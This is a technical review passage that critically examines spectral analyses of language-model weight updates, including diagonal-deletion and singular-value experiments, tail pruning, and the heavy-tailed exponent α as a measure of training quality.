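### Deleting the diagonal

Qi and colleagues tested edited versions of 28 updates on five maths benchmarks and averaged the scores. The table shows seven of them.

| Training step | Before | Full update | No diagonal | Off-diagonal only | Out-of-frame only |
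|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distillation | 31.3 | 49.2 | 28.9 | 31.3 | 18.5 |
| Klear-Reasoner, SFT | 21.2 | 60.4 | 56.1 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Klear-Reasoner, RL after SFT | 60.4 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| MiMo-7B, SFT | 9.6 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 57.6 | 44.7 |
| MiMo-7B, RL from base | 9.6 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 39.9 |
| Eurus-2-7B, RL from base | 35.8 | 42.1 | 38.6 | 36.4 | 41.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, RL after distillation | 49.2 | 51.8 | 54.4 | 43.8 | 51.7 |

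In 25 of the 28 steps, the full update raised the average by at least one point. Without the diagonal, 24 of these 25 models each stayed within 4.3 points of its score with the full update. The other, the distilled model, lost 20.3 points and scored below its base model.

Some of the gains were smaller than 4.3 points, so a model could lose its whole gain and still stay within that limit. The result still mostly holds when measured as a share of the gain. The median model kept 97% of its gain, and 20 of the 25 kept at least 80%. Eurus-2-7B lost 3.5 points of its 6.3-point gain. But reinforcement learning had changed its weights by only 0.1%, and the diagonal held less than 0.1% of that update's energy, so deleting the diagonal should have made almost no difference. The loss is more likely test noise, which Qi and colleagues put at about 3 points.

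The same reasoning weakens the main result. When the diagonal is nearly empty, removing it will do little harm whether or not singular values matter. Only the two SFT updates with large diagonals can test whether they matter, and for these Qi and colleagues also removed a random component of the same norm, averaging over three random draws. Removing the diagonal lowered the distilled model's score by 20.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the random component, but it lowered Klear-Reasoner's score by only 4.3 points, compared with 15.2.

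If the random removal subtracted a random matrix, it was also an imperfect control, because it would have added noise of roughly 9% and 11% of the weights' norm without removing anything the models had learned. Deleting an equally large share of the off-diagonal entries would be a closer match.

### Why the distilled model needed its diagonal

After the deletion, the distilled model often revised its reasoning repeatedly without reaching an answer. The word "Wait" appeared 172 times per response on average, up from 46. Qi and colleagues treat the model as an outlier and attribute this to heavy distillation.

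He and Cao's measurements suggest a more specific cause. In this same pair of models, the attention output matrices had grown by about 36%, while the other six types had shrunk by 3% to 5%. Multiplying a matrix by a constant changes only the diagonal of P, so deleting the diagonal would shrink the attention outputs by about a quarter and change the scale of the other matrices only slightly. Qi and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. The largest shift in each matrix averaged 7.9% of the top singular value, with a standard deviation of 11.5%, which is about what we would expect if one matrix type grew by 36% and six shrank slightly.

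In Klear-Reasoner the corresponding shift was 8.6% with a standard deviation of only 2.5%, so the matrices changed scale by more similar amounts. Undoing that change disturbs the balance between them less, which may be why the model's performance hardly dropped. If so, the diagonal mattered because it set the overall scale of each matrix type, not because of the detailed shape of the spectrum. Deleting the diagonal and then restoring only the average scale of each matrix type would test this.

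### Restoring the old singular values

Zhu, Cong and colleagues edited the spectrum more directly when they restored a model's original singular values after RLVR, the experiment mentioned earlier. They kept the trained directions and mixed the old and new singular values:

W(t) = U₊ [(1 − t)Σ₀ + tΣ₊] V₊ᵀ

At t = 1 this is the trained matrix. At t = 0 it has the old spectrum, and provably no other matrix with that spectrum is closer to the trained one. Its distance from the trained matrix is then the size of the change in the singular values.

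The model kept most of its gain at t = 0, but that edit moved the weights only about 3% as far as training had, which is 0.1% of the update's energy. A random edit of that size might have been just as harmless. Training with the spectrum fixed from the start, as described earlier, is a better test. When the singular values were trained too, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 29.6% on maths, against 29.4% with them fixed, and its spectrum drifted by just 0.0065%.

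They also compared a distilled model and an RLVR model, both derived from Qwen2.5-14B. In the distilled model, the singular values changed by about 1% in most matrix types and by up to 40% in the attention output, which matches the growth He and Cao found in that model. In the RLVR model, they changed by about 0.0006%. Researchers have therefore seriously tested whether a model can do without its spectral changes only in models that supervised training changed heavily, and the results from those models differ.

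### SFT and reinforcement learning in the same frame

After removing the diagonal, Qi and colleagues tested which of the other two parts produced the gain. For reinforcement learning updates, either part alone often came close to the full update's score. The parts were less interchangeable for SFT updates. Either part of Klear-Reasoner's SFT update alone made the model worse than its base, but the two together raised its score to 56.1.

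The size of the update may explain this better than the training method. Reinforcement learning changed Klear-Reasoner's weights by 0.2%, compared with 29% for SFT. The effects of small changes roughly add up, and a model may reach most of its possible accuracy with only part of the update. After a large change, the parts of the network have adapted to each other, and they may not work together if only half the update is applied. Testing a random half of each update would show whether the division into off-diagonal and out-of-frame parts matters.

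The out-of-frame test also can't separate the effect of an update's direction from the effect of which matrices are changed. Square matrices have no out-of-frame part, so keeping only that part of the update returns them to their starting values. All four attention matrices in OLMo 2 7B are square, so the "out-of-frame only" edit changes only the feed-forward matrices.

When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the off-diagonal parts of the two updates were almost at right angles. Qi and colleagues compared the cosines between these parts with those of random matrices of the same shapes. The cosine was significantly negative in six of twelve cases, significantly positive in three and indistinguishable from chance in three. They take the negative cosines as a sign that reinforcement learning partly reverses SFT's changes, as Jin and colleagues had proposed.

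Such a reversal would undo at most about 0.14% of the SFT change, because the cosines stayed below 0.008 and the reinforcement-learning updates were at most 0.17 times as large as the SFT updates. Updates trained separately from the same base were more alike, with cosines from 0.003 to 0.146, excluding the 14B pair whose starting point is in doubt. The paper is also inconsistent about that pair's base score, listing it as 17.2 for one model and 49.1 for the other even though it gives both the same base.

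All these scores come from maths tests. Several of the models are general assistants that scored below 12% on them, and DPO lowered the chat model Zephyr's score from 5.7 to 3.1. The edits therefore do not show which part of an update makes a model helpful, polite or willing to refuse.

### Keeping only changes among pretrained directions

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* that the useful part of a reinforcement learning update lies inside the pretrained frame and that the rest does harm. They first keep the k strongest directions of the update, then keep only the part of the result that connects the k strongest input directions of the starting matrix to its k strongest output directions. They tried several values of k and reported the smallest that roughly preserved the score. The table gives average accuracy on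 the AIME 2025 competition over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | k, share of full rank | Before RL | After RL | Edited | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 1% | 24.0 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 89% |
| Polaris, 4B | 10% | 63.4 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 75% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think, 32B | 1% | 70.8 | 75.8 | 75.1 | 87% |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero, 7B | 30% | 19.6 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 98% |

If the method works as described, this would be strong evidence of reuse. The connections among the top 1% of directions on each side make up 0.01% of a square matrix, so a random update would have only 0.01% of its energy there. The result would also be hard to reconcile with the earlier argument, in *The Path Not Taken*, that RLVR steers updates away from the strongest directions.

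However, the reported sizes do not fit the description. DeepScaleR has 196 attention and feed-forward matrices, whose shorter side is at most 1,536. At 1% of full rank, each table of connections would be no larger than 15×15, or about 44,000 numbers across all 196, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues report 9 million. A count in the millions would fit a low-rank update written in the complete frame. In that case, the second step removes nothing from a square matrix, and the edit mainly shows that the strongest 1% of the update's own directions are enough. The controls are some evidence against this reading, because versions without the projection did worse.

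Qi and colleagues also tested DeepScaleR and got nearly the opposite result. The out-of-frame part alone scored 51.7, almost the same as the full update, while the off-diagonal part alone scored 43.8, below the starting model. But the full update gained only 2.6 points in that test, which is within the noise. The AIME results, which suggest that the out-of-frame part is unnecessary for maths, are better evidence because the gains are larger and come from repeated sampling.

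The edit sometimes improved a model. On one set of coding problems, the 32B model's score rose from 67.6% to 69.1%. With 256 attempts per problem, an edited model solved 26 of 30 AIME problems, one more than before the edit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the discarded part had suppressed useful behaviour. But the edit also moves the model back towards its starting point, and Altaf found that scaling down a whole update can raise both pass@1 and pass@8. Zhang, Yu and colleagues do not include uniform scaling among the controls in their main results.

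The method worked less well after long training. JustRL, a model trained for more than 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, scored about 43% on AIME 2024 after the edit. Zhu, Cong and colleagues measured 53% for the unedited model and 31% for its starting point, so the edit kept roughly half the gain, allowing for differences between the two tests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute the lost part of the gain to learning outside the pretrained frame. They suggest that the share of a gain that survives the edit could show whether training reorganised old abilities or added new ones. Longer training may instead spread useful changes over more directions than the cutoff allows.

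### Is the tail of an update noise?

Small cutoffs work and updates resemble random matrices, so the many weak directions of an update, its tail, might be noise. Abro and Tahir (2026) base a repair method on this idea in *Spectral Unforgetting*. They assume that an update consists of a few meaningful directions plus independent random errors from training on small batches, and that these errors damage abilities unrelated to the task.

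Their method uses a cutoff that the statisticians Gavish and Donoho derived for recovering a low-rank matrix from noise. For a square matrix, the cutoff is 2.86 times the median singular value, and the method deletes every direction whose singular value is below it. This removes at least half of the directions in any matrix. The cutoff is also higher than the upper edge of the noise, which is about 2.48 times the median. In the scaling used earlier, a planted direction becomes visible at a strength of 1, but the method keeps it only above √3, or about 1.73. Keeping a weaker direction would not reduce the total error, because it is too distorted.

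Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points, 55 rose by at least 3, and the other 41 changed by less. They compared their repair with WiSE-FT, which scales down the whole update, and with training a rank-16 LoRA adapter from the start.

| Method | Damage repaired or avoided | Gains on other tests kept | Accuracy on trained task kept |
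|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the tail | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Scaling the whole update | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |

Deleting the tail also restored safety behaviour that fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened, although the method uses no safety data.

Much of the tail was therefore harmful or unnecessary, and here choosing directions by strength did better than uniform scaling, unlike in Altaf's retest of Timber. The comparison covers only one scaling factor, and a milder one would keep more of the gains and repair less of the damage. But the tail was not pure noise, because deleting it removed more than a quarter of the gains on other tests, and random errors are unlikely to have produced those gains. Gupta pointed out that a signal spread thinly over many directions can be invisible in the spectrum. This method would delete such a signal along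 with the noise.

In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two rank-64 LoRA adapters with DPO, one on tasks that need quick, direct answers and one on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Keeping only the 16 strongest directions of each adapter reproduced most of its visible effect on behaviour, while keeping only the other 48 left the model close to its base. When they combined the strong directions of one adapter with the weak directions of the other, the model behaved as it did with the adapter that supplied the strong directions.

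Zhang, Jin and colleagues then applied the same restriction during training, cutting the update back to its 16 strongest directions after every step. This worked much less well than ordinary training, especially on unfamiliar problems. They infer that the tail supports learning even though it does little in the finished adapter. A simpler explanation may be that every new direction starts out weak, in the tail, and the repeated cuts delete useful ones before they can grow into the top 16. The LoRA row in the table above shows a similar contrast. Limiting the rank during training lost nearly all the gains on other tests, whereas cutting the finished update kept most of them.

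The word "tail" means different things in these studies. In a matrix with 4,096 directions, all 64 directions of such an adapter would be among the top 2%. So Zhang, Jin and colleagues' tail may correspond to directions that Abro and Tahir's cutoff would keep.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow studied the smallest singular values of the weight matrices themselves. They found that these values depart from the predictions of random matrix theory, as the largest do, and that setting them to zero harmed language models more than removing values from the middle of the spectrum. This happens because a singular value measures only how strongly a matrix responds to an input of standard size, and inputs can be larger in some directions than in others. A direction with a singular value of 0.1 and a typical input of 100 contributes as much to the output as one with a singular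 value of 1 and an input of 10. They also found that the directions belonging to the smallest singular values overlap with those in which the model's activations vary.

This applies to updates too. The cutoff used by Abro and Tahir minimises the error in the weights, which is the right goal only if inputs are about equally strong in all directions. A better test of whether a tail is noise would be to keep its singular values but randomise its directions. If the tail is noise, the model should behave the same.

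### Reorganisation in a complete frame

Qi and colleagues conclude that pretraining builds a structure and that post-training mainly reorganises how it is used. For square matrices this cannot be false, because any update can be written in the complete pretrained frame. Deleting the diagonal of P barely narrows the claim, since 99.98% of the entries in a 4096×4096 matrix remain free.

The claim becomes more informative if the frame includes only some of the pretrained directions. Zhu, Cong and colleagues tested this on a vision-language model that went through two rounds of reinforcement learning, first for spatial reasoning and then for controlling a robot. They reduced each matrix to its strongest 90% of directions, both before and after training. They then found the best reconstruction of the trained matrix within the old input and output spaces, allowing any mixing and any singular values.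 The median reconstruction left 87% of the change unexplained, measured by norm, and 99% when they kept only the strongest 20% of directions.

By contrast, keeping the old singular values and letting both sets of directions rotate freely left only 1.8% unexplained. This is not strong evidence for an inherited spectrum, because chance would give a similar figure, about 2.2% for a 2048×2048 matrix. There is also no random control for the other reconstruction's large failures, and nearly any update would rotate some of the closely spaced directions near the cutoff across it.

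These results nevertheless conflict with the idea that reinforcement learning mostly rewires the strongest pretrained directions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues could still be right about the part of the update that improves maths scores, since most of the update may not affect those scores. To settle this, researchers would need to keep only the update's connections among the top 1% of directions, report the size of that part, and compare the result with keeping an equally small block from the middle of the spectrum.

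## Heavy-tail exponents as a measure of training quality

Most comparisons so far needed a second set of weights, either the model's starting weights or random numbers. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, argue that the model's own weights are enough to judge how well it was trained. According to their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, good training gives each weight matrix a heavy-tailed spectrum, and an exponent, α, measures how heavy the tail is. If α does measure training quality, developers could use it to check for overfitting after post-training without test data.

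### From a weight matrix to α

For an N×M weight matrix W, with N at least as large as M, the method forms the correlation matrix X = WᵀW/N. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W divided by N. Martin and Mahoney then fit a power law to the density of the large eigenvalues:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

A low α means a heavy tail with a few very large eigenvalues. Doubling λ halves the number of eigenvalues above it when α = 2, but leaves only 1/32 of them when α = 6. Martin and Mahoney found that nearly all exponents in trained networks lay between 2 and 5. Users of the method now usually take values from 2 to 6 as a sign of good training, values below 2 as a sign of over-training, and values above 6 as a sign of under-training.

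In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), they describe how a spectrum reaches this state. The spectrum starts out like that of a random matrix. A few eigenvalues then leave the noise range as spikes, the rest of the spectrum begins to decay, and eventually a power law describes the whole tail. Too much regularisation leads to a last phase, rank collapse, in which the layer loses most of its information.

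A standard estimate of α uses the k largest eigenvalues and a cutoff λ_c, which is the next eigenvalue below them:

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_c)

Suppose a matrix has the eigenvalues 4, 2.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With k = 4, the cutoff is 1 and the four logarithms add up to 3.15, so α = 1 + 4/3.15, or about 2.3. If the largest eigenvalue were 40 instead of 4, α would fall to 1.7, which would count as over-trained. The estimate also depends on k, and k = 2 gives 2.8 for the original list.

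Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher automates the choice:

1. It computes the eigenvalues of each layer's correlation matrix.
2. It tries many cutoffs and estimates α from the eigenvalues above each one.
3. It keeps the cutoff with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the fitted power law and the actual eigenvalues.
4. It reports α for each layer, which users compare with the range from 2 to 6 or average over the model.

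Some researchers skip the search and always use the upper half of the eigenvalues, which can give a very different α. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) applied WeightWatcher to 10,000 untrained 512×512 layers. The average α was 11, but individual values ran from 3.5 to 57, and 17% of these random layers counted as well trained. With the upper-half method, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives pure noise an α of about 2.1 for a large square matrix and about 3.5 for a 1024×4096 one. Noise in these shapes therefore always counts as "well trained", so the usual range does not apply to the upper-half method.

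### The original evidence and the theory behind it

Martin and Mahoney tested their idea on more than 50 pretrained image models from 15 architectures. They multiplied each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averaged the results. Within a series of similar models, such as the ResNets, this weighted α correlated well with the reported test accuracy. In 2021, Martin, Peng and Mahoney extended the approach to language models.

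The models in such a series differ mainly in depth, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would also correlate with accuracy. A few later measurements also go against the theory, which predicts a lower α for better models. Mason-Williams and colleagues found an average α of 3.9 for GPT-2, 4.0 for the better GPT-2 Large and 4.8 for Pythia-1B, which had the lowest loss of the three. However, this is a small sample, and Pythia uses a different tokenizer, so its loss is not strictly comparable.

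In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to give α a theoretical basis. They start from a statistical mechanics model in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, and they put the measured spectrum into the resulting formulas. In this theory, α = 2 marks both ideal learning and the boundary beyond which a layer overfits. They tested the theory's assumptions on a small three-layer network and report that a second condition for ideal learning agrees closely with α, both there and in large pretrained models. Because both measures are computed from the same spectrum, their agreement doesn't show that either measures how well a model performs.

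Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) offer a different explanation in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*. They trace heavy tails to correlations in the data, to the later stages of training, when randomness has less influence, and to structure in the eigenvectors. Their model predicts a power law with an exponential cutoff. They acknowledge that other distributions, such as the log-normal, can look the same as a power law in real data.

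### Uses in training and pruning

Several methods use α to treat layers differently. AlphaPruning (2024) sets how many weights to remove from each layer, and *AlphaDecay* (2025) sets the weight decay for each module. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) uses α to give layers different learning rates and reports up to 1.5 times faster training. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) uses similar measures to predict the risk that a model reveals its training data.

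These methods can succeed even if α doesn't measure quality. Attention and feed-forward matrices have different shapes and roles, and a rule based on α may work because it treats them differently. A good control would assign the same set of learning rates by matrix type and depth, without using α.

A model can also train normally and still have very high α values. In a small story-writing model described in *Regional Tiny Stories* (2025), α averaged 22.5 and reached 89 in one feed-forward matrix. The paper suggests that such values could indicate instability or too many parameters. They might only mean that training had left the spectra close to their random initialization.

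### Replacing layers that a network can spare

Mason-Williams and colleagues make the most direct challenge to α. They adapt an argument that Dinh and colleagues made in 2017 about another supposed sign of good training, the flatness of the loss around a solution. Two networks that compute the same function perform equally well, so a measure that gives them very different values cannot measure performance.

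Many spectral measures fail this test. Scaling one layer up and the next one down, as in the earlier example of value and output matrices, leaves the output unchanged but can change the largest eigenvalue, the Frobenius norm or the weighted α to almost any value. Plain α stays the same because it depends only on ratios between eigenvalues.

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested plain α by replacing whole layers. Zhang, Bengio and Singer had already shown that trained networks often contain layers whose weights can be reset to their values from before training (re-initialisation), or sometimes replaced with new random ones (re-randomisation), with little loss of accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%, and then replaced one layer at a time.

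| Layer | α after training | Accuracy change, original starting weights | Accuracy change, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | −39.9 points | −86.9 points |
| 2 | 4.2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | 4.2 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 | 3.8 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Replacing a layer's weights with new random ones reduced every network's accuracy to chance, while restoring the initial weights did little harm in the middle layers. Yet both replacements produced a similarly wide range of α values, mostly above 6. Some networks that failed had α near 5 in the replaced layer, and many that still worked had a layer with α far outside the good range. Within layers, the rank correlation between α and accuracy averaged −0.05.

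The signs of the weights explain part of the difference between the two replacements. When the researchers gave the new random weights the signs of the original starting weights, accuracy partly recovered. Training had apparently kept many of the pathways that the starting signs set up. α depends only on eigenvalues, so it could not reflect this match between layers.

The researchers repeated the random replacement in larger pretrained language and image models. For the language models, they measured accuracy as the share of next tokens predicted correctly on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The image models classify ImageNet photographs.

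| Model and replaced matrix | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Average α of new matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, query/key/value | 43.9% | 43.6% | 22.9 |
| Pythia-1B, query/key/value | 47.7% | 41.6% | 33.6 |
| Pythia-1B, first feed-forward | 47.7% | 32.2% | 29.3 |
| Vision transformer, query/key/value | 79.1% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| ResNet34, first layer | 73.3% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| ResNet34, downsampling layers | 73.3% | 15.8% | 6.8 |

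Randomising one of GPT-2 Large's attention matrices barely changed the network. In ResNet34, by contrast, 43% of the randomised downsampling layers had α in the good range, although the network had lost most of its accuracy. Pythia-1B is a less convincing example of a network that barely changes, since it lost 6 to 15 points in these tests. Restoring its initial weights gave similar results, and none of the replaced matrices had α between 2 and 6.

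### How much the replacements prove

A supporter of the theory could reasonably reply that a randomised matrix is untrained, so a high α describes it correctly. The model keeps working because the other layers do enough of the computation, and α was meant to measure how well one layer is trained, not how much the model depends on it. The experiment therefore refutes the inference from a bad layer to a bad model, but not the claim that high α indicates little training.

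Averaging α over layers, as many users do, doesn't make it a reliable measure of the whole model, because damage to one layer can ruin the network while changing the average only slightly. ResNet34 has 37 layers with an average α of 3.4. Randomising its first layer reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 0.4%, but would raise the average α only to about 3.7.

A cleaner argument, which needs no random layers, is that rescaling weights can change α without changing the function a network computes. Suppose two hidden units have input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both eigenvalues of WᵀW are 1. Multiply the first unit's input weights by 10 and divide its output weights by 10. If the units use a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the network computes exactly the same function, but the eigenvalues are now 100 and 1. Such unequal scaling changes the shape of the spectrum, and therefore α. The same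 rescaling works on the up and down matrices of a language model. Ordinary training may rarely produce such extreme scaling, so α could still correlate with quality in practice.

Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend measures that use data. One measure, how often a unit was active in either the replacement layer or the original but not both, had a rank correlation of −0.78 with accuracy. Comparing this result with α's isn't fair, though, because the measure requires the original layer as a reference, whereas α uses only the new weights. A developer couldn't use it to judge whether the original layer was good.

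Other proposed signs of generalisation have similar problems. *Position* (2025) found that small changes to the optimiser or training settings could reverse the conclusions from norms and flatness measures, even when accuracy stayed the same.

### Training without the "right" α

In the paper's strongest experiments, the researchers controlled α during training. They wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, fixed the singular values to give a chosen α, and trained only the directions U and V. They compared networks with α fixed at 2–6, 10–12 and 18–20, ten per group, and found no statistically meaningful difference in accuracy. The group with the highest α reached 90.2%, well below the 96.8% from ordinary training, so freezing the spectrum did lower accuracy.

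A second experiment started with all singular values equal to 1 and trained different parts of the decomposition:

| Parts trained | Final accuracy | Final average α |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of directions and the singular values | 97.5% | 34 |
| Input directions and singular values | 97.4% | 33 |
| Output directions and singular values | 96.5% | 26 |
| Both sets of directions | 95.5% | about 100,000 |
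| Singular values only | 37.2% | 10 |

The network closest to the recommended range was by far the worst. The networks were small and the task was easy, but the result agrees with the language-model experiments by Zhu, Cong and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning worked about as well with the singular values frozen as without freezing them.

Most trained models have α between 2 and 6, which Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute partly to the usual way of choosing starting weights. They trained 410 networks from starting spectra of different shapes, and networks that started with a higher α generally ended with a higher one. Those that started above 6 learned the task while α drifted down towards the usual range. Those that started between 1 and 3 failed to learn, but their starting spectra were close to rank 1, so most of the input may not have passed through the layers. Their failure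 therefore may not be evidence that very low α is itself harmful.

The theory's supporters apparently have yet to publish a reply. They can still claim that ordinary training usually lowers α from its random starting value and tends to bring models into the same range. A layer with a very high α may therefore have hardly changed during training. This is a useful hint for a developer who knows how the layer started, but it doesn't show that the layer needs more training or that the model would benefit.

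### When a power law is the wrong curve

α is hard to interpret if the eigenvalues don't follow a power law in the first place. For each of 145 matrices in GPT-2 Large, Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether a power law fitted better than four alternatives. It never significantly beat a log-normal distribution or a power law with an exponential cutoff, and the cutoff version fitted significantly better in 18 matrices. Even the comparison with a plain exponential, which has no heavy tail, was inconclusive in 131. In the small digit networks, where the researchers could pool eigenvalues from 100 models, three of the alternatives fitted significantly better in every layer.

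The mismatch may grow with training. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) followed the open OLMo 2 models through pretraining and found that after about 100 billion tokens the spectra of attention heads developed several peaks, a shape no single exponent can describe. They conclude that a power-law tail is necessary but not sufficient for better performance. The frozen-spectrum experiments, however, suggest that it isn't strictly necessary, at least for small networks.

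### A stable mark of a model's ancestry

α may be more useful for tracing where a model came from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, estimate it from the upper half of the eigenvalues of every attention and feed-forward matrix, which gives 224 numbers for Llama-2-7B. To compare two models, they compute the rank correlation between the two lists of α across layers for each of the seven matrix types, then average the seven results. This identified the right base model, out of eight, for 98.4% of 128 fine-tuned models.

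However, high similarity does not prove shared ancestry. The paper reports a similarity of 0.91 between Pangu-Pro-MoE and Qwen2.5-14B and treats Pangu-Pro-MoE as a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B's family. But LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, which it lists as unrelated, score 0.92.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also predict a model's benchmark scores from those of the three models with the most similar α values. Across 499 models, the average error on MMLU was only about 2 points. Much of this accuracy may arise because a model's nearest neighbours will often share its base model and therefore much of its knowledge. In a stricter test on two model families, limited to models that had gained more than 5 points over their base, the predicted rankings were significantly related to the real ones in seven of eight cases. The exception was MMLU for Llama-2-13B.

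The method is based on finding similar patterns, not on the assumption that lower values of α are better, so this success doesn't confirm Martin and Mahoney's reading of α. The paper even describes layers with larger α as over-trained and those with smaller α as under-trained, the reverse of the usual interpretation.

### α before and after alignment

A statistic can identify a model's ancestor only if post-training leaves it nearly unchanged, so it is a poor guide to what post-training did. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report an α of about 2.85 for both Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a post-trained version of it. Their similarity scores for Llama-2-7B allow a comparison with random noise. Noise strength is measured relative to the spread of each matrix's weights, so 10% noise corresponds to an update with about 10% of the weights' norm.

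| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Similarity of α pattern |
|---|---|
| Vicuna and Nous-Hermes, tuned on instructions | 0.99 |
| Two Chinese-language versions | 0.97 |
| Noise, 10% | 1.00 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.99 |
| Noise, 100% | 0.98 |
| Noise, 200% | 0.96 |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.40 |

For typical post-training updates, the 10% row is the closest comparison. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* examined eight pairs from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and found average changes below 13% of the weights' norm. Noise of about that size leaves the similarity at 1.00, against 0.99 for the instruction-tuned models. The real updates may have disturbed the pattern slightly more than noise would, but the difference is no larger than the rounding step. These particular updates may also differ in size from the noise.

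The measure also misses some changes. If post-training raised α by 1 in every layer, the order of the layers would stay the same and the similarity would still be 1. A high score also doesn't mean that the model still works. Altaf found that noise with 12.7% of the weights' norm ruined Qwen3-0.6B's performance on maths. Noise as strong as the weights left Llama-2-7B's similarity at 0.98, though it would presumably do much more damage to the model.

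Training on instructions doesn't seem to change the singular values in a distinctive way either. Borodin and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 2 on general text, code, maths or instructions, and the spectra barely changed in any case. The adaptation was in the singular vectors, which α doesn't measure.

Some developers nevertheless use α to monitor alignment. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes running WeightWatcher on checkpoints of a Polish language model during a variant of DPO, to find layers with too much or too little training. This preference training aimed at style and formatting, not safety, and ran for 3,800 steps with a learning rate of 0.0000007. If a weight's steps went randomly up and down, they would move it by only about 0.00004, compared with a typical weight's size of around 0.02. Steps that mostly agreed in direction would move it further, but α probably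 still reflected Bielik's pretraining much more than its alignment. Fitting α to the update alone would remove the pretrained weights from the measurement. To tell whether alignment caused a change in α, the developers would also need to add random noise of the same size as the update to the starting checkpoint and measure α again.

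## Whether spectra can detect over-constrained training

The most developed spectral test for over-constrained training checks whether a model has fitted its training data too narrowly. It can be run on the weights alone, without test data, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from small networks trained for an extremely long time. There is only indirect evidence that spectra can show whether a model was held too close to its starting point or trained to refuse too much.

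### How to find a correlation trap

The test counts correlation traps, which are outlying eigenvalues that remain after someone shuffles the entries of a weight matrix. For an N×M matrix with N at least as large as M, WeightWatcher finds them in four steps:

1. It puts all the entries in random order, which gives a new matrix W.
2. It computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N.
3. It fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to them.
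4. It counts the eigenvalues that lie further beyond the law's upper edge than chance fluctuations would explain.

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) interpret correlation traps as a sign of overfitting. These traps are outliers in the spectrum of a layer's weight matrix after its entries have been randomly shuffled. The name is misleading, because shuffling destroys every correlation between entries. The number of traps depends on the values in the matrix and hardly at all on their original positions, so a working layer and a scrambled copy of it will have about the same number, although the copy computes nothing useful.

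A single huge entry can cause a trap. It acts like a planted direction, so by the threshold given earlier it separates from the noise at about (NM)^(1/4) standard deviations, or 64 in a 4096×4096 matrix. Prakash and Martin prove a stricter condition, √N + √M standard deviations, or 128 in the same matrix, which is sufficient but not necessary.

A nonzero average weight can also cause a trap. In an N×M weight matrix, it adds a constant matrix whose only nonzero singular value is the average times √(NM). In a 4096×4096 matrix, an average of 1/64 of a standard deviation is enough, so a very slight shift in the weights of a large model could count as a trap.

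### Late collapse in small networks

Prakash and Martin studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes over the images. Test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps, then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They saw a similar decline in a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113.

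| Measure | Memorised only | Best test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, traps in layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Digits, traps in layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Digits, average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition, test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Addition, traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Addition, average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

These figures don't fully support some of their claims. They write that test accuracy returned to chance, but chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for addition. They also write that α averaged about 2 at peak accuracy in both networks, but the digit network's average was 2.9. They call α an early warning, but by their own description it fell below 2 just after test accuracy had dropped.

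The addition results conflict with the usual interpretation of α. At the best checkpoint, four of the eight matrices had α below 2, which is supposed to indicate overfitting. After the collapse, all eight had α between 3.2 and 5.0, inside the range for good training. Prakash and Martin argue that this network overfits in every phase and that traps distort the fit. If so, α is hard to interpret here without a separate measure of overfitting.

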